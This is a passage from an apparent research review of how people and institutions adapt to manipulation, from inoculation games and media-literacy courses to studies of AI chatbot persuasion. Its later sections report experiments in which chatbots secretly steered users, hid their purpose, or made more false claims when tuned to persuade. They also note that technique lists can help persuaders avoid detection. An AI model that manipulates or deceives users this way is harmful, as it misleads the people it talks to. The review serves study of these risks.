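It is less clear what the viewers learned. Every headline in the field test used a manipulation technique, so the test can't show whether viewers got better at telling manipulative headlines from others or just became more likely to suspect any headline. Viewers who saw manipulation everywhere would have chosen "none of these" less often and scored better. People could also skip the advertisement, and those who kept watching may have been more attentive than the comparison group, which the researchers matched to them only on demographics.

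Recognising a technique in a quiz also does not mean noticing it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, and conclude that inoculation has only a limited effect in that setting. Even people who notice a technique may not judge the facts any better. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise five experiments by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and others, with 7,286 participants. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they became better at telling true from false only if they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

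### Do the games teach judgement or suspicion?

Most early studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* reported that players believed fake news less afterwards, and concluded that the games worked. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed 13 of these experiments, with 17,867 participants. In eight, people played one of the two games. In the other five, used as comparisons, they played Tetris or no game. All participants rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after.

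Because people gave ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could measure discrimination without the assumptions behind d′. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random fake one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect judgement. They measured response bias separately. The table shows how much both measures changed, in standard deviations.

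| | Inoculation games | Tetris or nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| More disbelief of all news | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

Players became more suspicious of news in general, but their judgement improved by little more than that of people who had played Tetris.

The original researchers inferred that people's judgement had improved because, in several experiments, belief in fake items fell further than belief in true ones. But a higher threshold for believing anything can produce the same pattern. Suppose people believe 93% of true items and 50% of fake ones, which gives a d′, the measure of how well they tell the two apart, of 1.5. If they raise their threshold by half a standard deviation, they will believe 84% of the true items and 31% of the fake ones. Belief in fake items has fallen about twice as far,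 but d′ is still 1.5.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reached a much more favourable result. They pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and also separated discrimination from response bias. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and neither made people more sceptical in general. Two of the researchers had also worked on the YouTube study.

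The two analyses conflict less on discrimination than their titles suggest. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham estimated a gain of 0.08 standard deviations, but the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.4. They failed to find an improvement but didn't rule one out, and a larger set of experiments can detect a gain that a smaller set misses.

The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. One possible cause is that many early game experiments showed far more fake items than true ones. One used 18 fake tweets and three true ones. Participants who notice that nearly everything is fake have good reason to be more suspicious the second time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Go Viral!* also made people more suspicious in experiments with equal numbers of true and fake items.

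Another likely cause is how reliably the technique indicated the right answer. Simchon and colleagues included experiments with videos, which the earlier reanalysis did not. In the video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the manipulative post contained the technique and its neutral counterpart did not, so people who had learned to spot the technique knew what to look for. The technique is a less reliable sign in real news because, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out, reputable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language. A player who has learned to spot such language may start to doubt true stories that use it.

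In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford says the larger analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes the method. If they share a flaw, such as using fake items that are unrealistically easy to spot, more experiments like them won't correct it. Stafford cites Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence for scepticism, but they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage, not inoculation.

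*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) is a better independent check. Four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated one of the original *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets, testing 353 students in total. Playing the game lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Players didn't get better at telling the two apart. False tweets still outnumbered true ones three to one, which could itself have made students suspicious, but students who played Tetris instead saw the same mix and became only slightly more suspicious.

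So *Bad News* by itself seems mainly to make people more suspicious. The evidence for videos is stronger, but it comes mostly from tests in which recognising the technique is enough to get the right answer. Inoculation doesn't have to make people more suspicious, though. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one version made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, and left their judgements of true statements practically unchanged.

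The games can also be improved. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including both inventors of *Bad News*, found that players judged news better when the game included exercises with feedback. This suggests that people need practice at judging items as well as knowledge of the tricks. But giving feedback requires knowing the right answers, which is easy for old headlines but much harder for new claims.

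### How quickly the effects fade

Adaptation has to last, but most inoculation studies test people within minutes. In the YouTube experiment, the typical viewer answered the question about 18 hours after seeing the video. In one *Bad News* experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the added suspicion had disappeared after nine weeks unless participants had taken repeated tests in the meantime. This may matter little if suspicion was most of what they had gained.

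*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on why the protection from inoculation fades. Inoculation by text or video could still work after a month, but the effects of games faded faster. Forgetting seems to explain much of the decline, because boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson slowed it.

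Someone therefore has to keep giving boosters. At the price of the YouTube campaign, showing a video to 100 million people every month would cost about $60 million a year. A government or a large platform could afford that, but protection would fade if the institution lost interest or if its leaders preferred a gullible public.

### Inoculating people against AI

Few experiments have tested whether inoculation works against AI persuasion. Five relevant ones appeared between August and October 2026, and only two taught people about persuasion techniques in advance.

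Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested people on falsehoods written by AI. They used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed. They then sorted the strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and to fear, and wrote a briefing about them. The briefing included practice at spotting the strategies and a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't prove a claim false.

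The researchers then assigned 749 Americans to this briefing, one of three alternatives or no briefing. Each person rated how believable they found 20 claims, 13 of them AI-written falsehoods and seven true. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but this effect was not statistically significant. On topics that participants called unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80. Belief in true claims did not fall.

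These results are mildly encouraging, but people made little visible use of the lesson. Those who received the full briefing named one of its strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for how they rated false claims, compared with 1.3% for those who received no briefing. People whose briefing covered strategies were also more likely to drop out, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated.

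In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people judged isolated claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested prebunking in live conversations, where 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. Some of the chatbot's messages contained scripted manipulation, including flattery and favouritism towards particular brands. Some participants learned about these tactics beforehand, while others got a warning during the chat whenever a separate AI system detected one.

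| Help received | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60% |
| Briefing beforehand, with a writing exercise | 59% |
| Warning during the chat | 54% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63% |

Only the simple warning during the chat differed significantly from no help. But with 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that warnings work better than briefings. Participants could also flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that actually was manipulative. The simple warning changed what people did but didn't make them better at flagging manipulation.

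*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful goal. Some participants used an interface that highlighted manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained which hidden incentive it might serve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. Because the interface exposed incentives as well as tactics, the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from naming the tactics. Outside an experiment, a protective tool may not be able to reliably identify a chatbot's incentives.

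The other two experiments used only the first part of McGuire's method, the forewarning. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. The views of participants who received no warning moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively, cut this change by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no further measurable difference. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

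Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found something similar with 1,500 British adults and 60 policy issues. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no information. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

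Halving a chatbot's influence is good only if the influence was harmful. Neither experiment compared misleading arguments with honest ones, so the warnings may have just made people more skeptical of everything the chatbot argued. A user who discounts every argument by half is less likely to be misled by a bad case for a policy but also benefits less from a good one. Orchinik and Rand say that researchers still need to test how such warnings affect beneficial persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to disclosures.

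*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes something closer to McGuire's full method. It argues that people need to experience the ways AI systems fail, not just read about them. In a safe setting, for example, students might try to catch a chatbot misleading them, and a teacher could then show them what they missed.

### A persuader with no tricks to spot

Technique-based inoculation works only if someone can name the technique beforehand and the audience can then recognise it. The misinformation that fact-checkers collect often uses techniques that meet both conditions. Guo and colleagues found emotional appeals in about 65% of the claims they studied, and appeals to authority in about as many.

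An AI can persuade people without the tricks that *Bad News* and the YouTube videos teach them to notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence. Such a chatbot can calmly offer one specific, plausible claim after another without insulting anyone or spreading a conspiracy theory, so someone trained to look for scapegoating and false dilemmas may find nothing wrong.

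Disclosure still worked against that chatbot because it revealed the purpose of the conversation, and participants could take that purpose into account however the chatbot argued. But disclosure requires someone who knows the purpose to reveal it honestly, and a deceptive campaign has an incentive not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

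A list of techniques can also help the persuader. Developers could tell a model to avoid whatever the public has learned to distrust, or to use the list as a guide. When Guo and colleagues gave a model their findings about which strategies go together, simulated readers rated its falsehoods more believable (2.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.68). Briefing the simulated readers more than cancelled this increase, but the researchers didn't test this on people.

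Teachers could add selective evidence to the list of techniques, and Orchinik and Rand's warning already includes it. But selective evidence is much harder to recognise than a false dilemma, which is visible in the sentence itself. Users can notice that a chatbot has left out the studies that contradict it only if they know those studies exist, and users who know that are already much harder to mislead.

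## Media literacy teaching, training and warning labels

Lessons about particular tricks don't help much against a persuader who doesn't use those tricks. Media literacy interventions teach general skills for judging sources and claims. They take anywhere from a couple of minutes to months, and the longer ones seem to achieve more. Warning labels require even less effort from readers than short lessons do, because someone else has already checked the item and readers only have to heed the warning.

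### Ten tips from Facebook

In April 2017 Facebook put a list of "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' feeds in 14 countries. One tip was to be sceptical of shocking headlines. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested the tips on 4,907 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterm elections. A randomly chosen group read the ten tips, and everyone rated the accuracy of real headlines, some from mainstream news and some from stories fact-checkers had found false.

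The tips lowered the share of people who thought a false headline was accurate from 32% to 24%, while the share for mainstream headlines fell only from 57% to 55%. People became more inclined to disbelieve headlines in general, but these averages imply that they also got better at telling true from false, with discrimination (d′) rising from about 0.64 to 0.83. Players of *Bad News* mostly did not improve in this way.

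About three weeks later, roughly a third of the improvement remained. The researchers also checked web-browsing records for some participants and found no measurable change in how often those participants visited false news sites.

The tips had less effect in India. Guess and colleagues gave an online sample of Hindi speakers six tips adapted from Facebook and WhatsApp campaigns in the country. Three quarters of the sample were college graduates. Belief in false headlines fell from 49% to 44% and belief in mainstream ones from 63% to 60%, and a few weeks later there was no detectable effect. Many people had barely absorbed the tips, and only 28% could answer all the questions about them correctly, while about two thirds of the Americans passed a similar check.

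Interviewers also surveyed 3,744 people face to face in a largely rural part of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. The tips had no measurable effect on them, although they believed 62% of the false headlines and so had the most to gain. Only 11% used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online sample, so most had little experience of judging headlines on a phone. They also had much less education and heard the headlines read aloud, and the study can't show which of these differences mattered.

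Other tests of short lessons have had mixed results. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. In Hungary, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* tested an intervention that appealed to people as experts who could help their relatives. Four weeks later, participants believed fake political news less, by 0.27 standard deviations, and believed real news just as much. But a second statistical test of their ability to tell the two apart favoured the conclusion that it had not improved. Published studies may also overstate the benefits of these interventions because, as *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* points out, researchers may not publish studies that find no effect.

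### Fourteen weeks of classes in Bihar

Governments that teach media literacy usually do it in schools, over months. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the first randomised trial of such a course, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early*. The trial involved about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. Students in a randomly chosen half of the villages took four 90-minute media literacy classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students in the other half took four classes in conversational English instead.

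The course used examples of false health claims. Students learned about their own biases, how to judge a source and when to share a message. In one exercise, a student played a child responding to a parent who repeats misinformation at a family dinner, which is difficult where children are expected to defer to their elders. A state agency offered the four classes as an official course with a certificate, and students attended three on average.

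In the weeks after the last class, the researchers asked students to judge eight health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Those who had taken the course were better at telling true from false by 0.32 standard deviations. Four months later, the researchers phoned a random subset of about 2,000 students, and the advantage was still 0.26. These students were also better at judging political stories from the 2024 election campaign, by 0.31 standard deviations, although the course had avoided politics. Their parents had also improved at judging health claims.

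| Teaching | Time it takes | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | Minutes | Belief in false headlines 32% → 24% | 33% → 29% after about three weeks |
| Tips, India, online | Minutes | Belief in false headlines 49% → 44% | None detectable after a few weeks |
| Tips, rural India | Minutes | None detectable | None detectable |
| Classes, Bihar | Six hours over 14 weeks | Discernment up 0.32 standard deviations | Up 0.26 after four months |

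The Bihar trial is the best evidence so far that teaching can produce lasting adaptation in people. The effect lasted for months and carried over to a subject the lessons had not covered. The students seem to have learned a habit rather than a theory, since they were no better than the control group at defining concepts such as media bias.

The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the media literacy teachers and the English teachers separately, so part of the effect may come from better teachers. All the students had volunteered for a course. The course also changed students' behavior less than their stated views. It had no overall effect on whether they chose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine or agreed to become local "truth ambassadors", although boys became more willing to take part.

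It is also unclear whether the number of hours made the difference. Amar and colleagues note that an earlier one-hour training session in India had no effect, which suggests that the amount of training matters. But their own course also had specially trained teachers, group discussion and the backing of a trusted agency, and they warn that it may have worked partly because such an engaging course was rare in Bihar. They put the cost at $4.84 per student, or under $1 if ordinary schoolteachers taught it, but it is unknown whether those teachers would get the same results.

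### Leaving the page

Tips such as Facebook's mostly involve looking closely at a story. Professional fact-checkers more often use lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Some listeners did something similar during the 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast when they tried another radio station. Both methods have the advantage that whoever made the fake usually doesn't control the other source.

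Guess and colleagues suggest that lessons in lateral reading might have larger or longer-lasting effects than tips. But lateral reading takes time, and nobody can research every story in a social media feed. The Bihar course taught some similar checks, such as searching for other places a picture has appeared and looking at fact-checking websites. Because the course taught everything together, the trial can't show how much these checks contributed. They can't explain much of the improvement, because only 19% of the students used the internet.

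### Phishing tests at a hospital

In all these experiments, researchers asked people whether something was true. Pfänder and Altay suggest that most people already have the skills to recognise typical false news when prompted, but sometimes lack the motivation to use them. A better test of training is therefore what people do when nobody has asked them to judge anything.

Phishing provides such a test. A phishing email is meant to get the reader to click a harmful link or give away a password. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining which warning signs they missed. Employers know how many people received each email and how many clicked, information that national figures on fraud losses lack.

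*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system, through eight monthly phishing tests. Employees in the control group who clicked a phishing link saw only an error message. Those in the other groups who clicked got one of four kinds of training. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and it was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

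Training lowered the share of employees who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. If an email would have fooled 100 out of 1,000 untrained employees, it would still fool about 83 out of 1,000 trained ones, and an attacker may need only one. The content of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy, and training made almost no difference to how many clicked on the vacation message. Employees who had recently taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

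The effect was so small partly because few employees got training in any one test. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and about 10% clicked in a typical test. Many who didn't click in one test did in another, since 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

Employees who did see the training mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. This probably explains much of why they improved less than the volunteers in earlier laboratory studies, who spent far longer on the material. The hospital's employees saw the training during their workday, unlike the students in Bihar, who had come to a library to learn.

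Inattention may be only part of the problem. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than those who started one but didn't finish. Those who finished may have been more careful people, but if that were the whole explanation, people who finished a static page of advice should also have clicked less, and they didn't. The interactive exercise may therefore have taught something to the few who completed it.

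An earlier trial found even less benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months and found that this kind of training could make people more likely to fall for phishing. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that the training can lead to overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, the training produced a small improvement in the follow-up, but employees who got only a stern email about the consequences of clicking improved just as much. Most of the training's benefit may come from reminding employees that phishing exists.

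Lain and colleagues did find that employee reporting worked well. Enough employees kept reporting suspicious emails that the company could detect new phishing campaigns quickly. The security team can then act on a few good reports to protect everyone, including colleagues who would have clicked. This kind of adaptation depends on the institution acting on reports from its most alert members, and it doesn't require the average employee to improve.

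Ho and colleagues also measured clicks on fake emails but not how employees treated genuine messages, so an employee who stopped opening any links would have seemed to have learned to spot every fake.

### Labels on arguments written by AI

Training often fails because people don't pay attention to it, or because it comes long before they need it. Labels avoid that delay by appearing with the content. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some kinds of AI-generated content, and American legislators have proposed similar rules.

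*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed the label.

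The messages moved support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. The estimated gap between labelled and unlabelled messages was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval running from labelled messages being 1.7 points less persuasive to 2.0 points more. So the label may have reduced the effect slightly, but probably by less than a fifth.

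Readers weren't necessarily foolish to be persuaded despite the label, since Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages and the label described the AI as an expert. The quality of an argument depends on its evidence, whoever wrote it, and readers can't learn from the words "AI-generated" whether the evidence is sound or who wanted the message written. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a plain AI label also had no effect, but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its influence.

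Some other experiments have found that labels on text affect readers' judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author rather than a human. In another, people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily predict whether it changes their minds.

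Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That makes sense, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. Learning that AI made a picture therefore removes the main reason to believe it, but readers who learn that AI wrote an argument can still judge the argument on its merits.

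### Deepfakes that work despite a warning

Many people don't completely ignore a video even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. They also made a real video of an actor performing the same script, for comparison. Some participants first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was a deepfake.

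The table shows how many people in the second of the three experiments concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. In a control group that watched a version with noise drowning out the confession, 10% did.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| Deepfakes exist | 63% | 82% |
| This video is a deepfake | 47% | 66% |

The specific warning cut the deepfake's influence by about half. Some of the people it failed to protect didn't believe the warning. But about half of the participants who accepted that the video was fake still used it to decide that the person was guilty. The results were similar in the third experiment, in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat.

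There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants counted as accepting that the video was fake included some who had answered only "maybe", and anyone who thinks a confession has a fair chance of being real has some reason to suspect the person who made it. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that, because the whole case was fictional, participants may have treated the video as part of the story. If so, they may have called the character guilty as film audiences do, without believing that a real crime had taken place.

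Fiction probably doesn't explain everything, because similar effects occur with real politicians. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, American and Dutch viewers suspected that bizarre deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma were fake, but still thought less of both politicians after watching the videos.

A larger experiment, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), also found that warnings reduce the effect of a deepfake without eliminating it. People in Britain watched a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning considerably reduced how guilty he seemed, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video did. The warning described the accusation only as "likely to be false", so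 a little remaining suspicion may have been reasonable. The researchers also gave the witness a foreign accent to make her less credible, but participants found her slightly more convincing.

### When is it right to believe less?

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning also made people doubt the real video. People usually believe what others tell them. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes experiments in which researchers made participants suspicious of a message's sender. The participants caught more of the false messages but rejected more of the true ones. Hoes and colleagues found the same trade-off with news coverage of misinformation.

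Amar and colleagues reply that more doubt can be an improvement. Their course at first made students slightly more sceptical of true statements as well as false ones, but the students had started out believing nearly everything. The researchers argue that too much trust is a bigger danger than too little in India, where even well-known news outlets sometimes spread falsehoods. During the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, for example, Indian television showed video game footage as real combat.

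Whether they are right depends on how common falsehoods are and on how selective the extra doubt is. Suppose that a share p of the claims people meet are false, and that a lesson lowers belief in false claims by f percentage points and in true claims by t points. People then make fewer mistakes overall if

p × f > (1 − p) × t, which is the same as p > t ÷ (t + f).

Each lesson reduces mistakes only if falsehoods are more common than a certain level. Below that level, the lesson causes more mistakes than it prevents.

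| Intervention | Fall in belief in false items (f) | Fall in belief in true items (t) | Helps if the share of false items is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | 8 points | 2 points | 20% |
| Tips, India, online | 5 points | 3 points | 38% |
| News coverage of misinformation, United States | 0.14 on a four-point scale | 0.13 on a four-point scale | about 48% |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because Hoes and colleagues measured average ratings rather than the share of people who believed each claim, but the differences are large. The news coverage would help only someone for whom about half of all claims were false, which is probably a larger share than most people see in their news. A lesson that lowers belief only in falsehoods helps whatever the share of false claims. The Bihar course came close to this after four months, when the researchers could no longer detect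 any fall in belief in true statements.

The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that people doubt all true stories equally. The American tips mainly reduced belief in headlines that already seemed implausible, including some from little-known mainstream outlets, but Americans get most of their news from well-known outlets. Using records of what people read, Guess and colleagues estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%. The gain is small, but even people who seldom see false news would benefit.

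The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If believing a false claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the break-even point for the Indian tips drops from 38% to about 6%. The harms could be that uneven for emails that ask for a password, because an employee who wrongly ignores a genuine one may only have to make a phone call. For flood warnings, rejecting a true one does more harm than believing a false one, and even moderate general distrust could be deadly.

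### Who gains from doubt

A count of mistaken beliefs leaves out the liar's dividend, the benefit guilty people get when the public dismisses a genuine recording. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment offers some evidence that guilty people can benefit in this way. When they falsely labelled the real bribery video a deepfake, the share of viewers who concluded from it that Carter was guilty fell from 90% to 66%. With the same false label, the share for the influencer who had eaten meat fell only from 83% to 79%, and ratings of her guilt did not change significantly.

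The false label in these experiments seemed to come from a social media platform. A politician who dismisses a video as a deepfake is a less credible source because his motive is obvious, but he has supporters who would like to believe him. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* warns that uncertainty about what is real makes it easier for people to believe whatever suits them. Platforms could add to the problem if they label videos carelessly, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise them to be certain that a video is fake before saying so and to avoid general warnings.

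Teaching people to calibrate their trust can't fully remove the liar's dividend. Once fakes are common, even voters who reason correctly will have some doubt about real evidence of corruption, and a corrupt official benefits from that doubt.

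## How AI persuasion differs from earlier media

The argument that societies will adapt to persuasive AI because they adapted to radio, photography and advertising assumes that AI resembles those media in the ways that matter. Chatbots differ from them in many ways, but a difference weakens the argument only if it makes AI harder for people to resist or for institutions to control. In typed conversations, AI already persuades better than skilled people do. How much this matters outside experiments depends on how often people have such conversations.

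### How persuasive AI is now

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of the models, which argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. A typical version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

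The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 points |
| Picking the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies | +2.3 points for freely downloadable models, +0.6 for commercial ones |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 points |
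| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 points |

Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion less than the other methods tested, though it is the method many people fear most. Most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up produced more falsehoods without making it more persuasive.

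*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead |
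|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

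Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had changed people's minds, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they moved opinion by about 1 point more, a gain that was not statistically significant. The AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

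The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as theirs. The difference between them was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

This tie suggests that typing held the debaters back. They had typed about 34 words a minute, far fewer than people can speak, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. A champion debater might do much better against AI in a spoken debate, which the experiments didn't test.

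The AI also persuaded people to donate more real money than human canvassers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

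### Two-way conversation

Coughlin couldn't hear or answer a radio listener's objections to his sermons, but a chatbot can ask what someone objects to and respond. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of interaction, since the message was only 200 words and people in conversation almost certainly read more.

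People may also defend themselves less against persuasion by a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, because they didn't expect it to change its mind, and were persuaded more. This is worrying because inoculation is meant to train people to argue back. But few people care much about when to exercise, and they may argue harder about politics.

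Two-way persuasion is very old. Salespeople, canvassers and fraudsters have always been able to answer objections, and customers have learned to discount a shop assistant's compliments. The precedent for a chatbot may therefore be the salesperson rather than the radio. But one organisation can now use chatbots to hold millions of such conversations at once.

### Cost and scale

Until recently, persuaders had to choose between sending many people the same message and talking to a few people individually. The canvassers in the 2026 study earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. A language model can write its side of the conversation for a tiny fraction of that.

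But a campaign has to get people to talk to the chatbot. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that exposing people to a chatbot's arguments currently costs more than exposing them to conventional campaign messages. Participants in the 2026 study received about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute political conversation. At that rate, a million conversations would cost £2.8 million. A national campaign could afford this, but the supply of people who sign up for paid surveys is limited, and they may be easier to engage than other voters.

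AI persuasion may also be harder for institutions to stop. American broadcasters eventually took Coughlin off the air by refusing to sell him airtime. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone using such a model doesn't need a broadcaster and can ignore the safeguards that companies build into their own chatbots. They still need a way to reach people, though, so social networks and messaging services can limit the model's audience by verifying accounts.

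### More claims than anyone can check

AI seems to be more persuasive than the experts mainly because it provides more information. In the 2026 study, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more. Slowing the AI reduced both the number of claims it made and its influence, but the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so they can't be sure that the claims caused the difference.

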